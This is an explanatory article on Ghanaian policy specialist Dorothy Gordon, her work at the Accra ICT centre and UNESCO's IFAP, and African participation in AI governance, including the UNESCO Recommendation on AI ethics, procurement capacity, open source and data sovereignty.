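# Dorothy Gordon on AI ethics, inclusion and African participation in AI governance

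## Dorothy Gordon's career and the record of her views

Dorothy K. Gordon is a Ghanaian specialist in technology policy. From 2003 to 2016 she was the first head of the Ghana-India Kofi Annan Centre of Excellence in ICT (information and communications technology), a training institute in Accra. She later chaired UNESCO's Information for All Programme (IFAP), an intergovernmental programme on access to information and its ethical use. She also sits on the advisory council of Creative Commons, which publishes a widely used family of open copyright licences. Creative Commons introduces her in *Dorothy Gordon* as a Pan-Africanist and a feminist.

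Artificial intelligence is a fairly small part of Gordon's work, and her views on it matter mainly because of the positions she held. She chaired IFAP while UNESCO's member states negotiated and adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (November 2021), and she served on the Global Commission on Internet Governance and on an expert working group of the Global Partnership on AI. She came to these roles from development work and from running a public technology institute in West Africa, an unusual route into AI policy.

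### From rural development to technology

Gordon comes from Nsawam, in southern Ghana, but grew up in Britain and Nigeria before moving back for her secondary education. She studied at the University of Ghana and then at the Institute of Development Studies at Sussex, where, according to Yidan Prize's *Dorothy K. Gordon*, she trained as a development economist.

Her early jobs had little to do with computers. She did research on migration in Ghana, then moved to Senegal and joined ENDA Tiers Monde, an environment and development organisation. There she worked with an action research team in two rural regions and later edited the English version of the organisation's journal. Her next job was at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), where she designed and ran the Africa 2000 network, a multimillion-dollar environmental management project intended partly to help rural communities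 across the continent share their own technical knowledge with one another. This work may have led to her later support for technology that Africans build themselves, though that is an inference from the order of her jobs.

Gordon later held other UN posts in Zambia, Geneva and Bonn, and in India she became UNDP's Senior Deputy Resident Representative, overseeing one of its largest country programmes. While on special leave from the UN, she also worked in Ghana as a consultant on the US aid agency's Leland project, which dealt with telecentres, public places with shared computers for people who didn't have their own.

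### The Accra centre

The centre grew out of a state visit to India in August 2002. Ghana's president, John Kufuor, went to look for business partners, and the two governments agreed to cooperate on information technology. The centre opened on 9 December 2003. India provided the computers, software and communications equipment, trained the instructors and supplied the curriculum, while Ghana provided the premises and the administrative and technical staff. Gordon took charge in 2003 and left in 2016.

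Under Gordon, the centre sold training and consulting, and advised governments, regional bodies and technology companies. Its courses covered new technologies as they appeared, and she steered its policy and training programmes on open source software (software that anyone may use, study, change and share) in Ghana and other African countries. It also ran code camps and classes in information literacy for women, older people and rural youth. An annual innovation week encouraged start-ups and promoted the strategic use of open licences.

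Most public accounts of these achievements come from biographies of Gordon, the centre's director, and give no enrolment figures, budgets or outside evaluation. They are better evidence of what the centre tried to do than of how well it succeeded. They do show that she brought to later debates more than a decade of experience running a public institution that advised governments on technology and had started out with a foreign partner's equipment and curriculum.

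### IFAP and the powers of its chair

UNESCO created IFAP in 2001. Its overall goal, as ICEGOV's *UNESCO* puts it, is to help member states develop and carry out national information policies and knowledge strategies. The International Publishers Association, in *IPA Vice President at 13th UNESCO IFAP Council*, gives the six priorities of its plan for 2023 to 2029:

- information for development
- information literacy
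- information preservation
- information ethics
- information accessibility
- multilingualism in cyberspace

AI has no heading of its own there and fits most naturally under information ethics. When UNESCO's Sasha Rubel opened a Geneva panel on AI in April 2019, she cited IFAP's work on information ethics as part of the agency's record in the field, according to the transcript in ITU's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

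Member states run IFAP through its Intergovernmental Council, whose members are elected by UNESCO's General Conference, the meeting of all UNESCO members every two years. The council had 22 members in 2020, though an older account from Bibliotheca Alexandrina, the Egyptian library, gives 26. The council elects a Bureau of six, one from each of UNESCO's electoral groups. According to India Education Diary's *Pledging support to those most in need* (2020), the council unanimously re-elected Gordon on 2 March 2020 as chair for 2020 and 2021. Belgium, Jamaica, Malaysia and the Russian Federation became vice-chairs, and Oman became rapporteur.

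As IFAP's chair, Gordon could decide little alone. The Bureau's six member states act together and meet twice a year. According to *33rd Bureau Meeting of the Intergovernmental Council*, from the international federation of library associations (IFLA), the Bureau reviews and approves projects for support from IFAP's special funds, makes recommendations to the council, and sees that the council's resolutions take effect. IFAP helps governments write policy but cannot impose it, so Gordon had a platform and a share in some funding decisions, but no authority to set rules for AI.

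In early 2019, UNESCO had just finished a large set of indicators for judging how well a country's internet serves its people. IFAP's sister programme on media development endorsed their voluntary use, but IFAP's own response was milder. *Understanding UNESCO's Internet universality framework* (Chakchouk, 2020) reports that IFAP's Bureau "took note" of the indicators to inform its working groups.

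When she was re-elected, Gordon told the council that "we must focus at the country level", according to India Education Diary, and asked for better policies to improve the lives of the people who most need the programme's support. She had also worked at that level within IFAP as chair of its working group on information literacy, the skills people need to find, evaluate, use and create information. Bulgaria's Ministry of Transport and Communications says the group supports training, develops tools and indicators, and promotes information literacy in school curricula.

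A UNESCO publication on AI from these years is not evidence of what Gordon thought, because UNESCO's secretariat, its member states and IFAP's chair are separate actors.

Sources differ on her term as chair of IFAP. SDG Academy's *Institution* gives 2018 to 2023. Creative Commons, Yidan Prize, the speaker biography in ICEGOV's *Dorothy Gordon* and a second biography in SDG Academy's *Dorothy Gordon* all describe her as the current chair, but none of these statements is dated. Parts of such pages go out of date at different times. Yidan Prize lists her as current chair of IFAP and a former board member of UNESCO's Institute for Information Technologies in Education, while the SDG Academy biography that gives the dates of her term lists her as a former chair and current board member.

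The firm dates fit the SDG Academy version. Gordon already held the post in May 2019, and the vote of March 2020 was a re-election. The council's 11th session was due to run online from 22 to 25 September 2020, according to *UNESCO IFAP set to deliberate on challenges in building inclusive knowledge societies* (2020), a notice from IFACCA, the international federation of arts councils. UNECA's *12th session of the Intergovernmental Council for the Information for All Programme* (2023) lists the next session as taking place in Paris on 21 and 22 June 2023, which would have been a natural moment for a handover. The best reading is therefore that she held the post from 2018 to 2023, though only one source supports the closing year.

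As of 2026, Gordon is an Associate Fellow in the International Security Programme and the Gender and Growth Initiative at Chatham House, the London policy institute, according to Chatham House's *Dorothy Gordon*. She also heads the judging panel of the Yidan Prize for Education Development. According to SDG Academy, she sits on the boards of the Linux Professional Institute, which certifies open source skills, and 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online.

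### The ROAM principles

Gordon's biographers most often associate her with ROAM, a set of four principles for the internet: human Rights, Openness, Accessibility to all and Multi-stakeholder participation. Yidan Prize and ICEGOV both call her a strong advocate of ROAM and trace her advocacy to her work with the open movement. UNESCO's General Conference endorsed the principles in November 2015, and UNESCO extended them to AI in 2019. According to Chakchouk, then UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for communication and information, it did so because AI had been evolving within the internet's ecosystem.

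Under the first principle, the internet should respect the rights people already hold under international law, including free expression and privacy. As an example involving AI, UNESCO's presenter said at a Berlin session in November 2019 that platforms were removing more and more hateful and violent posts and, without due process, risked taking down legitimate speech as well. The transcript is in the Internet Governance Forum's *Formulating Policy Options for Big Data and AI Development* (2019).

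Openness means that anyone can build on the internet's resources, with open standards and open access to knowledge instead of "walled gardens". At the same session, Jai Vipra of IT for Change said that governments are under pressure to open their datasets, while the technology giants want exclusive control of their own. She argued for data commons under democratic control, which might help farmers anticipate drought and choose crops.

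Accessibility depends on price, language, disability and skills as well as a network signal. Alex Comninos, of Research ICT Africa, observed in Berlin that many people are online without a device good enough to take advantage of it. A count of internet users would not show this problem.

The last principle is that governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society should all take part in making internet policy. Brazil has a standing body for this, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which brings together officials, business, researchers and civil society. In the Internet Governance Forum's *Measuring a free, open, rights-based and inclusive Internet* (2018), Alexandre Barbosa, who runs a Brazilian centre for internet statistics, presented the committee as the country's working model of this principle.

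These principles can conflict. Open data lowers the cost of entering AI, but it can also undermine privacy. Chakchouk concedes that someone who combines several open datasets may be able to identify people whose names the publishers had removed. Chakchouk treats the four principles as a whole and does not rank them, so whoever applies them has to decide how to resolve such conflicts. Comninos still preferred ROAM to the newer talk of "AI ethics", arguing that societies have long had human rights law and experience in using it.

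UNESCO has 303 indicators, including a core set of 109, which countries use voluntarily to assess themselves, not to compete in a ranking. Before the launch, researchers tested whether the data could be collected in Nigeria. Enrico Calandro of Research ICT Africa presented the results to the Internet Governance Forum in 2018: 18 per cent of the indicators were readily accessible, 40 per cent would be difficult to find in the right form, and 41 per cent were almost impossible to locate. Surveys were sporadic, few figures distinguished urban from rural areas, and officials were often unwilling to release the data they had. A trial in Senegal ran into similar problems, and Calandro suggested a shorter list for developing countries.

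That finding is awkward for a framework that aims at inclusion, because the governments with the fewest statistics will find it hardest to show where their citizens are losing out. The programme continued nonetheless. Ghana was among the early participants, and by 2024 assessments had been progressing in more than 40 countries, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *2nd Generation IUI for an Inclusive Internet* (2024).

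Gordon's biographers show that she advocates the ROAM principles, but none includes a statement from her on what those principles would require of an AI system.

### Where her words survive

Her public appearances are easier to trace than her words. In date order, the main ones are these:

- **2018.** A photograph places her at re:publica, the Berlin conference on digital society. No transcript of a talk there has surfaced.
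- **November 2018.** She sat on the grand jury of the World Summit Awards, a prize for digital projects with social aims, when it met in Ghana, and spoke there as one of its experts. Again no text has turned up.
- **May 2019.** She gave a talk in Montréal on AI and international development, at the invitation of Jean Lebel, president of Canada's International Development Research Centre. AI4D's *UNESCO's Dorothy Gordon* provides a short summary, one sentence in her own words and links to a recording and to a Radio-Canada interview in French about AI and African development.
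- **2019.** She appeared among the speakers of the World Science Forum. World Science Forum's *Ms Dorothy Gordon* is a biography without the text of a talk.
- **March 2020.** Her remarks on re-election at IFAP concern policy at country level and "emergent issues" in general. The published account has nothing from her on AI by name.
- **Undated.** ICEGOV, a conference series on electronic government, and SDG Academy, an online education platform, both publish biographies of her without the text of a talk or lecture.

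The Montréal event is the most useful of these for understanding her thinking on AI. It took place three and a half years before the release of ChatGPT, so anything she said there about the technology's prospects was about an earlier generation of systems.

UNESCO's own sessions on ROAM and AI add nothing to the record of Gordon's views. She was not among the speakers whom the moderators introduced at the Internet Governance Forum's ROAM session in Paris in 2018 or at the WSIS Forum panel on AI ethics in Geneva in April 2019. She is also not on the Internet Governance Forum's speaker list for the Berlin session of November 2019. The speakers at these sessions were UNESCO staff and outside researchers. No statement by her on AI from 2024 to 2026 has been found.

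## The UNESCO Recommendation and Africa's part in making global AI rules

UNESCO's staff came to AI through their work on the internet. The Internet Governance Forum's *Artificial Intelligence for Human Rights and SDGs* (2018) contains the transcript of a session held in Paris that November. Guy Berger, who ran UNESCO's work on freedom of expression, said there that the agency applied the four ROAM principles to every internet question, including fake news and AI. His colleague Indrajit Banerjee added that ethical debate had come too late for earlier technologies, but that there was still time to do better with AI. Five months later in Geneva, according to ITU, Sasha Rubel said that applying ROAM to AI was still a work in progress and that no global ethical framework for AI yet existed.

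### IFAP turns to AI

IFAP's own work on AI grew mostly out of two of its six working groups, one of which deals with information ethics. That group's description of itself, in the University of Namur's *Information Ethics Working Group (IEWG)*, starts with phones, sensors and implants, which produce masses of data that feed AI applications. UNESCO's Xianhong Hu later made the link to the Recommendation explicit. *UNESCO's humanistic approach to information ethics*, by Hu, presents the Recommendation's ten principles as the answer to a question under IFAP's ethics priority about which direction technologies should follow.

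The working group on information accessibility has organised an online conference on AI every year since 2020, held on 28 September, the international day for access to information. The second was modest in size, with 76 speakers, just over 400 registrations and around 50 people online at a time, according to the University of Alberta's *AI4IA 2021* (2021). In October 2024 the two groups took the subject to African officials at a round table. ICEGOV's *Building Information for All in Africa* (2024) announced it as a way to start policy discussions with the continent's leaders. A year later, *AI4IA Conference Report 2025* (Souza Meyerholz and Klazar, 2025) listed among the conference's priorities that communities in the Global South should shape AI and not merely consume it.

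Gordon chaired IFAP during the first three conferences, but Cordel Green, a Jamaican broadcasting regulator, chaired the working group behind them. No remarks by Gordon at those conferences have been found. According to AI4D's summary of her May 2019 talk in Montréal, she spoke about AI's opportunities in the Global South and stressed that countries still needed to collaborate on responsible uses that benefit people.

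In November she sat on a panel about AI ethics and Africa. The session report in the World Science Forum's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes a woman's argument that regional frameworks matter as much as global ones, because countries with different traditions may identify more easily with a regional approach. Gordon was one of several women on the panel, so the argument cannot safely be attributed to her. Most questions from the audience were about conflicts of interest: who would define global norms for AI, and how they would be put into practice.

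### How governments made the Recommendation

That same month, UNESCO's General Conference told the Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, to prepare an international standard on AI ethics for its next session, in 2021. Azoulay appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020, and UNESCO (2020) announced in April that they had started work. They elected a South African chair, the University of Pretoria philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem (Burger, 2020).

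The experts worked online because of the pandemic and produced a first version between late March and early May 2020. UNESCO consulted on it from June to August. According to UNESCO, an online questionnaire drew more than 800 responses, and host countries and institutions helped run regional virtual meetings. The experts then revised the text, and UNESCO sent it to member states in September as the "first draft". Government delegates negotiated the text in April and June 2021 and approved a version on 25 June. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November.

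The opening lines changed from draft to draft. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) began with the agency's constitution and its mission of building peace in people's minds. The experts' revision, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), opened instead with AI's "profound and dynamic impact" on societies, ecosystems and human lives. By the end of the June meeting, the delegates had changed this to "positive and negative impacts" and added the environment, as UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) shows. Influence in such a meeting often consists of small edits like these, but the drafts do not identify the countries that wanted them.

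No published record lists Gordon among the 24 experts. Azoulay appointed them as individuals, so chairing IFAP would not have given Gordon a place, and government delegations did the negotiating in 2021. She may have had some informal influence, but there is no evidence of it, and no statement by her about the Recommendation has surfaced. Ruttkamp-Bloem, who chaired the expert group, had the clearest African role in the drafting. Her role is stronger evidence that Africans took part than that African ideas shaped the text, since the chair of a 24-member group has to find wording that the others will accept.

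### What the text contains

The adopted text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has no fixed definition of AI, because any definition would date. It covers systems that process information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, from the first research to the day someone dismantles them. Its ten principles are these:

1. **Proportionality and do no harm.** Use AI only as far as a legitimate aim requires, and never for social scoring or mass surveillance.
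2. **Safety and security.** Prevent both accidental harm and attacks.
3. **Fairness and non-discrimination.** Share the benefits widely, and give people a remedy when a biased system harms them.
4. **Sustainability.** Keep assessing the effects on society, the economy and the environment.
5. **Privacy and data protection.** Protect personal data throughout a system's life.
6. **Human oversight and determination.** Keep a person or legal entity answerable at every stage. As a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to humans.
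7. **Transparency and explainability.** Tell people when an algorithm has informed a decision about them, and let them ask why.
8. **Responsibility and accountability.** Make systems open to audit and protect whistle-blowers.
9. **Awareness and literacy.** Teach the public enough about AI and data to make informed choices.
10. **Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance.** Involve many groups, including marginalised ones, and revise the rules as the technology changes.

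Some of these principles will conflict. For example, fully explaining a decision may expose someone's private data. The Recommendation acknowledges such conflicts and leaves governments to resolve them case by case, within human rights law. ROAM also doesn't settle how to resolve conflicts between its principles.

The Recommendation applies its principles by setting tasks for governments in eleven policy areas: impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health. Several provisions deal directly with poorer countries. The most technologically advanced states have a "responsibility of solidarity" with the least advanced. Member states should also support research networks in which scientists from low- and middle-income countries participate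 more and take leading roles.

UNESCO also promised its members two assessment methods. A readiness assessment examines a country's laws, infrastructure, schools, research, economy and culture at one moment in what the drafters expected to be a long process. An ethical impact assessment examines a particular AI system. For example, if a ministry wanted software to choose which families receive a cash grant, reviewers would use the readiness assessment to check whether the country has a data protection law and officials able to supervise such software. They would use the impact assessment to identify which families the program might wrongly reject and how those families could appeal.

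The Recommendation is quite specific about the second method. Public authorities should first decide whether AI is suitable for the job. Governments should then identify likely effects on rights, especially those of marginalised people, and on work and the environment. Developers should test systems that may endanger rights before selling them, in real conditions if necessary. Outsiders should review the system, the public should be able to see the assessment where appropriate, and the authority that uses the system should keep monitoring it.

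### The argument for African seats

Gordon gave no full argument for African participation in making global AI rules. A plausible one can be reconstructed from her call for international collaboration and the positions she accepted. It has three premises, though neither the premises nor their wording is hers.

**People whom AI affects should help write its rules.** At the Paris session in 2018, Federico Salas Lotfe, Mexico's ambassador to UNESCO, gave the economic reason that AI will eliminate routine jobs above all, and that these are concentrated in developing countries. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue* adds that AI brings Africans different opportunities and problems from those elsewhere. If so, even well-intentioned rule-makers from other continents will probably miss some of them. Green made the moral case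 in 2025 in the report by Souza Meyerholz and Klazar, writing that "those most affected must have a voice" in AI's future.

This premise is hard to reject, but it proves less than its supporters tend to assume. Because AI affects nearly everyone, the premise does not settle how much weight each group should have. A government delegate may also be a poor substitute for the people affected, since sending a diplomat to UNESCO does not consult those who are offline. Nnenna Nwakanma of the World Wide Web Foundation pointed out in Paris that about half the world was still offline, and asked whether anyone could go ahead and leave that half behind.

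To influence global AI rules, delegates need a seat in the discussions, money for travel, a visa, and enough expertise to propose wording of their own. The UNESCO Recommendation addresses some of these needs by asking member states to ensure that poorer countries take an active part in international discussions of AI, through funding or equal regional participation, and to help people travel to the meetings. The preamble also acknowledges that low- and middle-income countries "have their own capacity but have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate". Those countries may have asked for that sentence, but nobody has shown that they did.

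**Every UNESCO member state has one vote in the General Conference.** UNESCO had 193 members when it adopted the Recommendation, including all 54 African members of the UN.

If all three premises hold, African governments should prefer to make AI rules in UNESCO or a similar body rather than in bodies whose founders choose the members. Rules made there take longer to agree and are usually less precise, because 193 governments have to accept the wording. Dana Morris-Dixon, a Jamaican minister, told IFAP's 2023 conference that an international response to AI could mean slow decisions and has to accommodate each country's legal and ethical landscape, according to AI4IA (2023).

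### Two bodies with chosen members

Gordon also sat on the Global Commission on Internet Governance, which Chatham House and CIGI, a Canadian think tank, set up in 2014 under Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister. She and South Africa's Anriette Esterhuysen were the two African women among its 25 members. The organisers picked them as individuals, and no African government had a right to a place. The commission delivered its final report in 2016 but could not require anyone to act on it.

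The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), launched in June 2020, combines member governments with working groups of experts. GPAI's November 2022 list includes Gordon in the group on innovation and commercialisation, with IFAP as her affiliation and Ghana as her country. That group built tools to help small firms adopt AI, worked on standard licences for sharing data and AI models, and had a project on farming. It is unknown when she joined or what she contributed. She was no longer listed a year later.

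Of the well over a hundred experts on GPAI's 2022 lists, only three were listed with an African country: Gordon, Alison Gillwald of South Africa and Teki Akuetteh Falconer of Ghana. All three were also listed with UNESCO. GPAI had no African member state until Senegal joined that November, so UNESCO, which has universal membership, seems to have given them a way into a body that their own governments had not joined.

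By the time of GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report 2023* (2023), six of about 150 experts (4 per cent) came from African countries. Three of the six, including an official of the country's digital ministry, were from Senegal, which was still the only African state among GPAI's 29 members. This suggests that state membership brings seats in the expert group. The experts wrote that more countries should be represented, "especially middle-low-income countries".

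Gordon had a seat among well-placed specialists, but even they doubted their influence. In their 2022 report, they made a stronger connection with member governments their overriding priority for the following year, and they were asking governments to give the specialists more attention.

### A text that binds nobody

One objection to all this is that African states won an equal say in a body that cannot make law. Member states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", and UNESCO cannot fine a company or overrule a government. Konstantinos Karachalios, of the engineers' association IEEE, made a similar complaint at the Geneva panel in 2019, before the drafting began. He said engineers could contribute standards and tools, but politicians had to regulate, and do so "yesterday, not tomorrow".

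At the same session, Amandeep Singh Gill, who then ran the secretariat of a UN panel on digital cooperation, argued in defence of ethics that it can guide people early in a technology's development, before laws cover it. The two positions are compatible if laws eventually follow. UNESCO's constitution slightly encourages this, because it obliges members to submit each recommendation to their competent authorities and to report on what they have done.

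Chile is the best example of legislative action after the Recommendation. According to a UNESCO headline, it launched a national AI policy and introduced an AI bill "following UNESCO's recommendations". This is progress, but "following" leaves it unclear how much UNESCO caused, and a bill is not yet a law. A UNESCO official told IFAP's 2023 conference about a forum on ethical AI in Namibia, though a forum does not change anyone's legal duties. A colleague described work with two eastern Caribbean states to implement the Recommendation. These are UNESCO's accounts of its own work.

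Readiness assessments have spread much further. In 2025 UNESCO reported that more than 70 countries had completed one or were doing so. No firm count for late 2026 has been found. The 2025 figure is a better measure of demand for the assessments than of their results, because a government can complete one without acting on the findings.

The Recommendation's influence on AI policy in Ghana, Gordon's own country, is unclear. The Government of Ghana's *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) describes itself as building on three earlier Ghanaian policies for the digital economy. It is not established whether a UNESCO readiness assessment informed the strategy, and timing alone does not show that the strategy resulted from the Recommendation.

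This evidence suggests the objection is about half right. The Recommendation has given many governments a checklist and a reason to start work, and it probably helped advance legislation in Chile. Nobody has shown that it has stopped a company or ministry from deploying an AI system.

### The 2026 Global Dialogue and the American withdrawal

The UN has since opened a second forum in which every state can take part. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325, cited in a consultation submission by ORBICOM (2026), a network of UNESCO professorships in communication. The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a speaker at the opening session called it "truly universal" and thanked ITU and UNESCO for coordinating the preparations.

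Every country could again attend, but the meeting had limited powers. Governments and other participants signed up in advance to speak, and the two co-chairs could include their points in a summary, according to the United Nations transcript of a thematic session. An African delegate can therefore put a problem on record there but cannot get a binding decision about it.

African representation is stronger on the UN's new scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members began three-year terms in February 2026. At least eight are from African countries, according to the list in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026): Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. That is a fifth of the seats, close to Africa's share of the world's population and about five times its share of GPAI's experts in 2023. The United Nations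 announced that the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, whom UNESCO helped to review, and that they serve in a personal capacity. The African members therefore do not speak for African states, though they can influence what governments accept as fact about AI.

The more serious weakness in the case for UNESCO is the absence of the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. The country left the agency at the end of 2018 and rejoined in July 2023, so it was not a member while other governments negotiated and adopted the Recommendation. In July 2025 the State Department announced that it would leave again, and under UNESCO's rules the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026. Azoulay put the American share of UNESCO's budget at 8 per cent, so the agency will have less money for work such as readiness assessments.

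American companies can still choose to follow the Recommendation, and member states can still require them to. An African government that wants its American suppliers to carry out ethical impact assessments will have to write that into its laws or purchase contracts, and employ people who can tell whether the suppliers have complied.

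## African capacity to judge, build and control AI

Gordon warned of a shortage of such people two and a half years before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. She spoke at Montréal's international relations forum on 28 May 2019, and the event page, CORIM's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on International Development* (2019), includes one sentence of her talk. She said a major problem with new technologies is that decision-makers have "no ability to judge whether the technology they're being sold" will deliver. This is her clearest recorded statement on AI, although it applies to new technologies in general.

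The forum announced that Gordon would discuss international collaboration towards ethical AI; the skills, data and regulation behind the innovation economy in selected African countries; and whether that economy could meet the continent's demand for "human-centred AI solutions". Neither the recording of the talk nor the French interview with Radio-Canada has been found, so her answer to the last question is unknown. According to AI4D, she based her warning on the way many developing countries had deployed earlier technologies.

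### From bad purchases to local capacity

Her warning supports a longer argument about why African countries need technical capacity of their own. Only parts of it are hers:

1. **African public bodies buy much of their technology from foreign companies.** Gordon described this in 2008, in her abstract for a panel by Miscione, Gordon and Johnston, in *Free and Open Source Software in Low-Income Countries*. Global companies were increasingly interested in selling to African governments, and some donors tied their funding to products designed by their own nationals. In 2026 Robert Opp, UNDP's chief digital officer, said that AI was entering countries through procurement and vendors faster than institutions could keep pace, according to a United Nations transcript.
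2. **Many of the officials who buy it cannot test the sellers' claims.** This is the Montréal warning. In 2008 she had already noted how little experience governments had of large IT purchases, and asked how to inform them of their options in the face of aggressive marketing.
3. **They therefore risk paying for systems that fail and then depending on the seller.** The risk of failure is implicit in what Gordon said, and in 2008 she also raised the cost to public budgets. The point about dependence comes from her co-panellist Gianluca Miscione, who wrote that open source can help buyers avoid being locked in to one vendor.
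4. **African countries need skills, data and rules of their own.** In the surviving texts Gordon only asks about this. Her 2008 abstract includes the question of what "real options" exist for transferring knowledge and building capacity. She ran a training centre for thirteen years, so her answer is fairly easy to guess, but it is still a guess.

The argument is weakest where it moves from judging technology to building it. An airline can inspect an aircraft it could not build, and a ministry can test an AI system that nobody in the country could have made. The two abilities overlap, because people often learn to find faults in AI systems by building some, but judging needs far fewer people and far less money than building.

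### What a buyer has to work out

In an invented example, a company offers a health ministry an AI tool that looks for a lung disease in chest X-rays. The company gives the tool's sensitivity as 95 per cent, meaning it flags 95 of every 100 people who have the disease. Its specificity is also 95 per cent, meaning it clears 95 of every 100 people who do not have it. The ministry plans to screen 10,000 people, of whom 200 have the disease.

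| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 alarms are right, or about 28 per cent. The seller has told no lie. The healthy outnumber the ill by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the disease does. In general:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

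Prevalence is the share of people screened who are ill, here 2 per cent. If the company had tested the tool in a hospital where half the patients were ill, 95 per cent of its alarms would have been right. If specificity fell to 90 per cent on the ministry's older X-ray machines, the share of correct alarms at 2 per cent prevalence would drop to about 16 per cent.

The tool might still be worth buying. Without it, the ministry would have to give all 10,000 people a full examination to find the 200 who are ill. With it, 680 examinations would find 190 of them. Whether that is a bargain depends on the price of the tool, the cost of an examination and the harm to the ten people it misses. Before signing, the ministry should ask at least these questions:

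- Whom did the company test the tool on, with what equipment, and how common was the disease among them?
- How well does the tool do on a sample of the ministry's own past cases that the company has never seen?
- Which clinics will examine the people it flags, and who will pay?
- Where will the company keep the X-rays, and may it use them to train other products?
- What happens if the company changes the tool, raises the price or closes down?

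An official could ask all of these questions without knowing how to build an AI system. But testing the tool on past cases requires digital records with reliable diagnoses, so even a country that only wants to buy AI well needs good data of its own. Chatbots are harder to judge because no single pair of percentages describes their performance. A tax office that wanted one would have to write its own test questions, with answers its staff had checked, and run them again after every update.

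### Open source as a basis for local industry

According to the Linux Professional Institute's *Meet our Board of Directors*, Gordon supports open source software because it builds "greater technology ownership, innovation and diversity". Under her leadership, the Accra centre ran its back-end systems entirely on open source software and hosted the Free Software and Open Source Foundation for Africa, whose council she sat on. The Linux Professional Institute described her open source training as a tool for growth and business creation when she joined its board in 2020.

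The business case for open source depends on who may change the product. The owner of proprietary software keeps the code and collects the licence fee. Local firms can adapt the product for customers, work that Gordon in 2008 called a "subsidiary market". With open source, a firm in Accra can study the code, repair it and sell support for it, and a ministry can keep the software when it changes suppliers. Gordon taught the strategic use of licences such as the General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Creative Commons licences let authors grant similar permissions for manuals, courses and other works.

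None of this guarantees that local firms will appear. Gordon wrote in 2008 that Africa had little capacity to deploy and maintain open source, and that local businesses in the field found conditions difficult. Kevin Johnston of the University of Cape Town, on the same panel, reported that the South African government had declared strong support for open source since 2001 but used little of it. Small firms there preferred proprietary products because they wanted problems fixed at once and trusted established brands. Johnston also pointed out that users of free software still have to pay for hardware, staff and moving data. According to the *2022 African open source technical report* (2022), a significant cause of South Africa's disappointing results seems to be that government procurement did not help develop local IT capacity.

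Anyone with the source code of an ordinary program has most of what they need to change it, but an AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that its developer sets by training it on data. Many developers publish the weights but not the data. A Ghanaian firm can then run and adapt the model, but cannot check what data it was trained on or rebuild it from scratch. The firm also needs chips and electricity to run the model, and engineers to maintain it.

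At a 2025 session of the Internet Governance Forum, Barbara Glover argued that open-source AI lets young Africans build applications without waiting for expensive proprietary software or advanced infrastructure. Participants also discussed poor internet connections and shortages of skills, data and computing power, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #67 Open-source AI as a Catalyst for Africa’s Digital Economy*. These points are compatible because a start-up can adapt an existing model at a small fraction of the cost of training a leading one. Openness also helps with judging AI, because a ministry can run an open model on its own computers and test it on confidential records without sending them to the seller.

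Ghana's purchasing rules may still hinder the adoption of open source software. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned company that hosts much of the world's open source code, and UNDP spent a week in Ghana interviewing people about how ready the government was for open source. One of their standard questions was whether procurement deters its adoption. They interviewed officials from Gordon's old centre, among others.

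### Control over data

Data protection limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Data governance is broader and determines who may collect, share, correct and use any data, including data that is not about people, such as rainfall records. Digital sovereignty is a country's practical control over the data, software and infrastructure it depends on.

A hospital can protect its patients' privacy and still keep its records in a format that no other hospital can read, which is a failure of data governance. A health ministry can get both right and still lose its records because a foreign cloud company suspends its account, which is a problem of sovereignty. Fosu (2026), writing from a Ghanaian AI laboratory, argues in *Enforceable Digital Sovereignty In Government Cloud Procurement* that governments can reduce this risk through their cloud contracts. These should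 limit the exposure of government data to demands from foreign authorities and oblige the supplier to help with a move to another provider. On this view, sovereignty depends partly on the skill that Gordon found missing, because someone in the ministry has to know which clauses to demand.

No statement by Gordon on data protection, data governance or digital sovereignty has surfaced, though data was listed among her topics in Montréal. In March 2026 the Second Deputy Speaker of Ghana's parliament said that a nation that cannot determine how others collect and share its data has limited sovereignty, according to Ghana News Agency's *Govt to introduce new Data Protection Bill to regulate AI* (2026). The government was then preparing a new data protection bill that would deal with AI and automated decisions, as the Ministry of Communications' *Keynote Address for the National Data Protection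 Conference 2026* (2026) confirms.

Enforcing such a law costs money. The interviewer in University of Oxford's *Teki Akuetteh* put the average budget of African data protection authorities at a tenth of that of Western ones. Akuetteh, a Ghanaian lawyer who helped draft several of the country's technology laws, called funding "a tricky issue".

### Ghana's strategy as a test

Ghana's AI strategy for 2025 to 2035, dated December 2025, largely supports Gordon's diagnosis. The government lists a skills gap, "low political will among government actors" and a shortage of accurate local datasets among the country's weaknesses. It also warns of errors and discrimination by models that foreign developers trained on foreign data. The government calls the strategy fully aligned with the UNESCO Recommendation, though Ghana's readiness assessment was still under way.

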